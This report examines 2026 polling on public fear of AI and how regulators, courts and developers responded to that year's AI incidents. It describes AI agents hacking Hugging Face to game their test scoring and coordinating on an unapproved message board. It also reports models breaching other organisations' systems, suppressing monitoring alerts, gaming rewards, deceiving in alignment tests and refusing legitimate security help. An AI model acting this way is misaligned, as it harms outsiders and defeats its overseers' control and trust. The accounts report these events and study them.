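The implant lawsuits suggest another risk. Many small companies build medical software on AI models rented from a large developer. If patients could sue the developer whenever such software failed, the developer might stop serving hospitals, which bring in little of its revenue. Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI and robotics, because the start-ups that sell the final product may go bankrupt before they can pay for the harm. Congress solved the problem for implants by protecting the suppliers, but doing the same for AI could be a mistake. DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw joint, whereas the developer of an AI model may be the only company able to correct a dangerous fault in it.

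## What surveys show about public fear of AI

Many accounts of hasty law start with a frightened public, so it matters how frightened people are, and of what. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI throughout 2026, but they often reported four different things as "concern": thinking AI is developing too fast, worrying about its effects, supporting a particular rule, and voting differently because of it. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but a poll in early summer found that very few ranked AI among their most important issues.

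### The pace of AI

The largest of these surveys came from the Pew Research Center, which questioned 5,119 adults in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. The most recent is a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describe its results. The *Economist* and the polling company YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI twice between the Pew and AP-NORC surveys. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) covers a Fox News poll from January.

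| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The six-point drop between the two YouGov polls, taken within three weeks of each other, probably reflects a difference in wording rather than a change of mood. Everyone in the early May poll chose one of the three answers, while 12 per cent in the later poll chose none. Among those who did choose, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71 per cent in the first poll and 74 per cent in the second.

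The same problem affects comparisons between Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll. Their headline figures are almost equal, at 63 and 64 per cent. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were unsure, and leaving them out raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, which would mean alarm fell by about ten points. If the unsure respondents would all have said "about right" when pressed, alarm hardly changed. Neither reading suggests a sharp rise after July, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

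The overall share of people who think AI is moving too fast has held steady, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans may be growing. In the two YouGov polls, Democrats were five to nine points more likely than Republicans to hold this view. In AP-NORC's September poll the gap was 22 points, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreeing. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Some Republicans may have adopted his position. The pollsters used different samples and question wording, so the gap may have grown less than it seems.

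### What people worry about

Job losses are the most consistent worry. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share expecting a reduction over ten years at 79 per cent.

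People worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone from 19 to 23 March. Of these, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier.

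Other fears rank higher when people have to pick only one. In an early 2026 Politico poll described by Draeger, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24 per cent named blackouts and 21 per cent named job losses. AI depends on data centres, which use a great deal of power, and people who live near a planned one can picture the effect on their bills. Privacy also ranks high when pollsters ask about it separately. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

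Loss of control also worries many people, though misuse worries them more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a second survey, released on 30 September under the same title as the first, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more. Some 52 per cent said humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said AI agents doing so by themselves.

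How many people seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question:

- In Quinnipiac's September survey, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, which Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
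- At almost the same time, YouGov found that 22 per cent agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Half disagreed.

These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could be very concerned, consider extinction unlikely, and reject the claim that everyone will die. Another Politico poll found that most people accept AI could destroy humanity. Landymore's (2026) headline for it, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates that finding, because people can accept that something could destroy humanity, as they can with nuclear weapons, without being terrified of it.

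People in the UK have much the same fears. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. The polling company Opinium interviewed people for the study from 16 to 22 April. In June, the UK's official statistics agency, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), asked how AI might harm people's lives. The most common answers included the difficulty of telling whether news is fake (81 per cent), the use of personal data without consent (77 per cent) and cybercrime (63 per cent). In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29 per cent were very concerned.

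### Support for rules

Large majorities of Americans support safety rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86 per cent wanted to require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down, and 9 per cent were opposed. In an online Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished on 20 September, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). Support for government action was already strong in May, when nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

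Support of this kind can change when a question mentions a specific drawback. Draeger reports that 37 per cent of people in the Politico poll would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions slower development, but only in general terms. A pollster who asked about standards that would delay a cancer drug by two years might well find less than 86 per cent in favour.

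People also seem more hopeful about AI in medicine than about its other uses. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 64 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in education, but respondents split almost evenly on health care, with 45 per cent expecting more harm and 43 per cent more good. Asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, and only 3 per cent on the AI alone. A legislature that followed these opinions would require a doctor to be involved, which would add to the cost of medical AI without stopping research on it.

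Many of the same people doubt that politicians would write good rules. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In AP-NORC's survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither, so a party that passed a strict law might not get credit for it.

### Effect on votes

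Strong opinions about AI had little effect on voters' priorities before the July incidents. In the poll that Jain discusses, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25 per cent thought so and still left AI out of their two most important issues. The remaining 2 per cent or so, about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, put AI in their top two. Among all voters, 6 per cent did. Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

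This is close to the opposite of probability neglect, since these voters called a terrible outcome likely but put other issues first. Some may have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may have believed it but assumed that no politician could help.

Jain expects opinion to shift quickly once people feel AI's effects themselves, and compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The comparison fits Birkland's account of focusing events. It also means that a poll from early June cannot show how much AI mattered to voters in the November elections, after the summer's incidents and warnings.

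Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major political races by October. In Quinnipiac's March survey, people opposed building a data centre in their community by 65 to 24 per cent, and 72 per cent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. If voters punish politicians over AI, they may do so over power bills sooner than over rogue agents. The resulting laws would restrict where companies can build rather than what researchers can study.

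### Opinion before and after the incidents

The best way to tell whether the incidents frightened people is to compare answers to the same question from before July and after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53 per cent in its late September survey.

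The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the September one was about as precise, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points.

The true change therefore probably lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. This makes a large, lasting rise unlikely, though concern could have risen in July and fallen back by September. The question may also measure this kind of alarm poorly, since a person could be horrified that AI agents attacked a company and still expect no harm in her own daily life.

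Reuters and Ipsos asked a broader question and found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. Reuters called this a new high, but it had first asked the question only in March. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

YouGov found signs of a faster change in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll of 18 to 21 September, and in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, a companion piece published after the September warnings. In the American poll, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. The warnings may have made people who were already uneasy more so,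 without persuading many others that AI does more harm than good.

The larger changes came earlier. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. On a similar question, Gallup's figure rose from 31 to 39 per cent between 2025 and 2026, though it had been 40 per cent in 2023. Gallup's numbers are lower largely because it lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent chose in 2026.

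Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned jumped once, from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with the wave of frightening press coverage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues described. It may therefore be an example of an availability cascade, though a popular new product set it off rather than a disaster.

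Among people under 30, concern fell slightly to 39 per cent in 2024 and then rose to 55 per cent in 2026. Over the same two years, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Because the rise was gradual and occurred among people looking for their first jobs, it looks more like a response to the labour market than a panic over one event.

### What warnings do to fear and trust

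Some critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or described its benefits, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the headlines.

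The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. These results are good evidence that readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide. They don't settle whether talk of extinction takes newspaper space or legislative time, which are limited, away from present harms. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and years of such headlines could have a different effect.

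A newer dispute concerns warnings from the developers themselves. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, thinks that such warnings alarm people. His essay *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026) responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace and to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi make part of this plausible, since headlines about catastrophe did raise concern about it. But the experiments varied only the message, not who delivered it. A warning from a company could frighten people more than the same warning from a professor, because companies seldom criticize their own products. It could also frighten them less, if they take it for advertising or find it reassuring that someone responsible is in charge.

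The polls suggest that many people heard the companies' warnings and some believed them. In the Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. King's College London found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs by about 2030. Neither result shows that the warnings changed anyone's mind, because people may have already held those views.

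If the September warnings increased fear, the small change in the Ipsos poll suggests they had only a modest effect on opinion about AI's impact on society. The warnings do not seem to have earned the companies much trust. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74 per cent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Ipsos poll 73 per cent thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the warnings came within weeks of the news about escaped agents, and either could have caused the distrust. To isolate the effect of the warnings, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to a company, an independent scientist or nobody, and measure both fear and trust.

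### Whether the fear is excessive

The worry about fear-driven policy starts from the claim that a salient event makes people more afraid than the danger warrants. Surveys can test whether an event produced the fear, and for 2026 they give only weak support for that, since most of the concern existed before July. It is harder to test whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger.

People's behaviour suggests unease more than terror. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. These users may still be deeply afraid of AI, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still dread what its successors might do. But high concern in polls need not lead to a boycott like the one in 1989, when frightened Americans stopped buying apples and ruined growers.

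Ignorance does not fully explain the fear of AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. People were rating their own knowledge, though, and some who follow alarming news may feel well informed. People who use AI seem less pessimistic about it. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 62 per cent of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47 per cent of all Americans. Using AI may reassure people, or those who dislike it may avoid it.

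Surveys alone cannot show whether any of these fears is excessive, because that depends on the size of the danger. By 2046, economists will be able to check whether AI reduced the number of American jobs, as 71 per cent of people told Pew it would. But nobody will be able to check in the same way whether 73 per cent was too many people to be concerned about human survival. That much concern would be excessive if the chance of extinction were one in a billion and reasonable if it were one in 20, and the answer "somewhat concerned" is compatible with either estimate.

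## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

Public opinion moved little after the AI incidents of 2026, but officials and companies responded. By early December, California had sued OpenAI, American and European regulators were demanding information, and members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. AI developers had also slowed some of their own work, for several reasons.

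### From the break-in to the September alarm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the agents under test broke into Hugging Face. The tests ran without some of the safeguards OpenAI builds into its public products. The main attack lasted from 8 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face stopped the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

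In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test. It then asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. In August, they concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and were trying to pass those answers off as honest ones. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

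OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not need to escape from it, and they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case, so it searched 481 million and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

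Other developers made similar disclosures. Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had gone online by itself and hacked another company (SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had meanwhile reported an incident from its testing of Claude.

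The loudest alarm came after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, saying that the leading developers were gambling with people's lives. Huamani (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from making the company's products sound powerful. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing, but it could still be wrong.

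Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said that AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly favours beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. A current senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

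Coxon's post revealed no new harm, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Axios pointed out that Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years. The July break-in may explain why his drew more attention, since it gave readers an example that came easily to mind. That is how an availability cascade would begin. But the number of views doesn't show how many people believed the warning, and one person can account for several views.

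On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

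Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company may well welcome a slowdown that preserves its position. That incentive is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

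Sharp thought everyone should calm down. He described the consequences of the Hugging Face attack as "exceptionally limited" and recalled that Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who in 2019 considered GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. Both points are fair, but the damage stayed small because the agents had a narrow aim and Hugging Face caught them. OpenAI's controls did not limit the damage, since the company did not notice the attack for a week.

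### Lawsuits, investigations and bills

| Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed on 16 November; undecided |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Under way; the agency has demanded documents and testimony |
| European Commission inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal investigations possible in December or January |
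| Three main proposals in the US Congress | None is law |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed on 9 November; no deadlines or common limits on risk |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

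OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support the claim that the problem is widespread. They do not establish whether OpenAI took enough care, because the other companies could also have been careless.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and vulnerable adults. Counting those lawsuits as a response to rogue agents would exaggerate the effect of the July incident. A separate coalition of 15 states responded to the incident by demanding more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

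The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began its investigation in the summer. CBS News reported in October that the agency had issued legally binding demands for information (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

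In October, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent questions to both companies, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The latest report, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (6 December 2026), said the Commission was still studying the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents.

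Some of the American proposals have a similar gap. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
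- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

A rule about releases would probably have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because a prototype led the attack and OpenAI says it never intended to release that model. Pennsylvania's announcement nevertheless says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, which suggests how easily people mistake the incident for a product failure. The SAFE AI Act fits the incident better, because an evaluator inside OpenAI might have asked who was watching the agents, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

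So the first two steps in the worry about public fear were only partly borne out. The alarm led to demands for laws almost at once, but no federal law had resulted by 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The obvious difference is that nobody died in the Hugging Face attack. Congress may still pass one of the proposals, and a second, worse incident might make it act faster.

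As Kingdon's theory predicts, the officials who moved first used existing laws, and members of Congress returned to earlier proposals. The existing laws included public nuisance and consumer protection, which are old legal ideas, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed halting new data centres and banning superintelligence.

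Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. The signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Governments adopted two binding conventions in about the same length of time after Chernobyl, but they could work through an existing international agency, and AI has no comparable body.

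### Why companies slowed down

The companies' own delays, the easiest place to look for any sign that alarm slows research, began before the July break-in and had different causes.

| 2026 | What slowed | Cause, according to the company or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training | Its monitoring showed the model gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month | Faulty tasks had outpaced its checks |
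| July | OpenAI tightened control of its research systems and shut down the prototype | The Hugging Face attack |
| July–August | Anthropic paused some evaluations and some training | Its own incidents and OpenAI's |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own alignment tests |
| October | Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations | It found its models taking unintended actions on real websites |
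| November | Anthropic delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety; no incident |

Some of Anthropic's delays came before the summer's alarm, so they cannot have been a reaction to it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was creating practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them, and that a model could earn its reward in some tasks by cheating. In April the company stopped changing the tasks, rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. In a separate security effort that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

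OpenAI also acted on its own tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model deceived more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so most customers who would have used the shelved model waited only about a month for a better one.

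The incidents themselves, rather than public fear, caused the pauses in July and August. OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing its unreleased models' hacking skills, and halted its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By the end of August, outside testing and most of the training had resumed, with stricter rules and automatic monitors. The companies lost research time because engineers had to repair a fault.

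Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

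That rules out the incidents as a direct trigger, but they may still have had an influence. In August Anthropic had written that the July incidents made better security more urgent than it had thought. Executives might also expect a cautious company to fare better with regulators and customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, and companies have an interest in presenting delays as a matter of principle.

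The six-week delay also seems to have changed less than its length suggests. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled its effect and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This may be partly because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but wanted a far longer slowdown, which he thought would probably need international agreement.

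If the estimate is right, the delay added little time for safety work. It probably held back little useful research either, as long as useful capabilities arrive on roughly the same schedule as dangerous ones. In November Amodei also paused the general release of Anthropic's new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. That decision may matter more to scientists outside the company, because medical researchers who would have used those models will have to wait, however quickly Anthropic trains them.

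### Costs to useful research

The best-documented drawback so far is that these measures slowed safety research, which alarm was supposed to help. Evaluators, who test what dangerous models can do, could not run some of their tests on Anthropic's newest models for several weeks. OpenAI restricted access to the prototype that had led the attack, so fewer of its researchers can now study why the model behaved as it did. Suspending internet access also makes tests less realistic, because many AI agents work online. These measures may well be worthwhile if they prevent another break-in.

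Misuse filters, which automatically block requests that look like help with hacking or biological weapons, can also hinder legitimate security work because they don't always distinguish attackers from defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face's security team asked AI models to help analyse the July attack, the models refused. The team used open-source models instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved organisations fuller access for security work, which is a sensible remedy but came after the emergency.

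Biologists face the same difficulty, because a question about how a virus enters human cells could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. If attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are malicious. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocks will be harmless. The filter could still be worth having, since one successful attack might do more damage than 9,999 interruptions, but the interruptions would still be a loss.

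Developers already had these filters in place before July, so the summer's alarm did not cause them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. Attempted misuse is therefore an observed danger rather than a speculative one, although an attempt does not prove that the model would have given dangerous help. If developers tighten their filters because of public pressure, alarm would be responsible only for the harm this adds to what the filters were already doing to legitimate research.

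Local opposition to data centres could reduce the computing power available for research. Axios reported in September that AI companies had learned from the backlash how quickly opinion could turn against them. But the polls had already found strong opposition in March, months before the Hugging Face attack, so rogue agents cannot have caused it.

When residents stop a data centre, research may lose less than the size of the cancelled project suggests. If the company opens an equally large centre in another county a year later, research loses one year's use of that centre. The loss is smaller if the company would have used much of the centre to run chatbots or generate videos, and larger if it can't find another site with enough electricity. A list of cancelled projects therefore gives an upper limit on the computing power lost, but little information about the medical or scientific research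 that people would have done with it. To estimate the loss to research, one has to check where the work went, as with stem cells.

Lawsuits might also make companies more secretive. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own publications as evidence. Boone reports that it cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could easily conclude that it is safest to publish less.

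Fewer disclosures would be a serious loss, because one company's disclosure can help others find their own failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed an attack, which led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Without that disclosure, the cases Anthropic found might still be unknown. Anthropic then urged other developers to search too.

There is little sign yet that companies have begun to hide more. OpenAI's August report did leave out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's account of the same attack. But California did not sue until November, so the lawsuit can't have caused those omissions, although fear of a lawsuit might have. Anthropic says it has agreed to give METR wide access to its records for an independent investigation.

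California says OpenAI was already secretive before anyone sued it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. If he is right, a lawsuit may be the only way to get the information. A court can punish a company for hiding an incident as well as for causing it, and the effect of lawsuits on openness depends on which brings the heavier penalty. Three weeks after the lawsuit began, it was too early to see any effect.

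### What rising investment does not show

People who doubt that alarm slows AI can point to big technology companies' spending plans. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets in 2026. That would be about 80 per cent more than in 2025, when they spent about $410 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of the increase is for AI.

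Those figures show that the expansion continued despite public fear, but they don't show whether fear slowed it, because nobody knows how much the companies would have spent in a calmer year. They might have spent the same $740 billion, or they might have spent $800 billion, which would mean that alarm reduced investment by $60 billion.

The total is even less informative because companies order chips and sign leases long before they open a data centre, so much of the spending in late 2026 follows from decisions they made before July. Any effect of the September alarm on investment might not appear until 2027 or later. Investment is also very different from useful research. Blocking a virologist's request doesn't reduce Amazon's spending on buildings, and a new data centre may do nothing for medicine.

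Researchers could learn more from a comparison like the one between anthrax and *Klebsiella*. They might track biologists whose work often triggers misuse filters and similar biologists whose work rarely does, before and after a developer tightens its filters.

### The school strike at Minab

An incident with far more deaths led to a much less definite response. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

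Nobody has publicly established what part AI played at Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role Claude had, if any, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

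In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI identified the agents as its own within five days of the first announcement and accepted responsibility. It later gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Bonta therefore had a known company to sue and a detailed account of what happened. Anyone who wanted to sue over the Minab strike, or write a law to prevent another, would first have to argue about whether a model, an old map or a rushed officer caused it.

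It might also have been all of them. Suppose a system suggests targets that are correct according to its data, but so quickly that officers stop checking whether the data are current. The software has worked as designed and a human has approved every strike, yet the children might still be alive if the military had not used AI. Neither a law about faulty models nor a law requiring a human to approve each strike would cover that case, but a limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour might.

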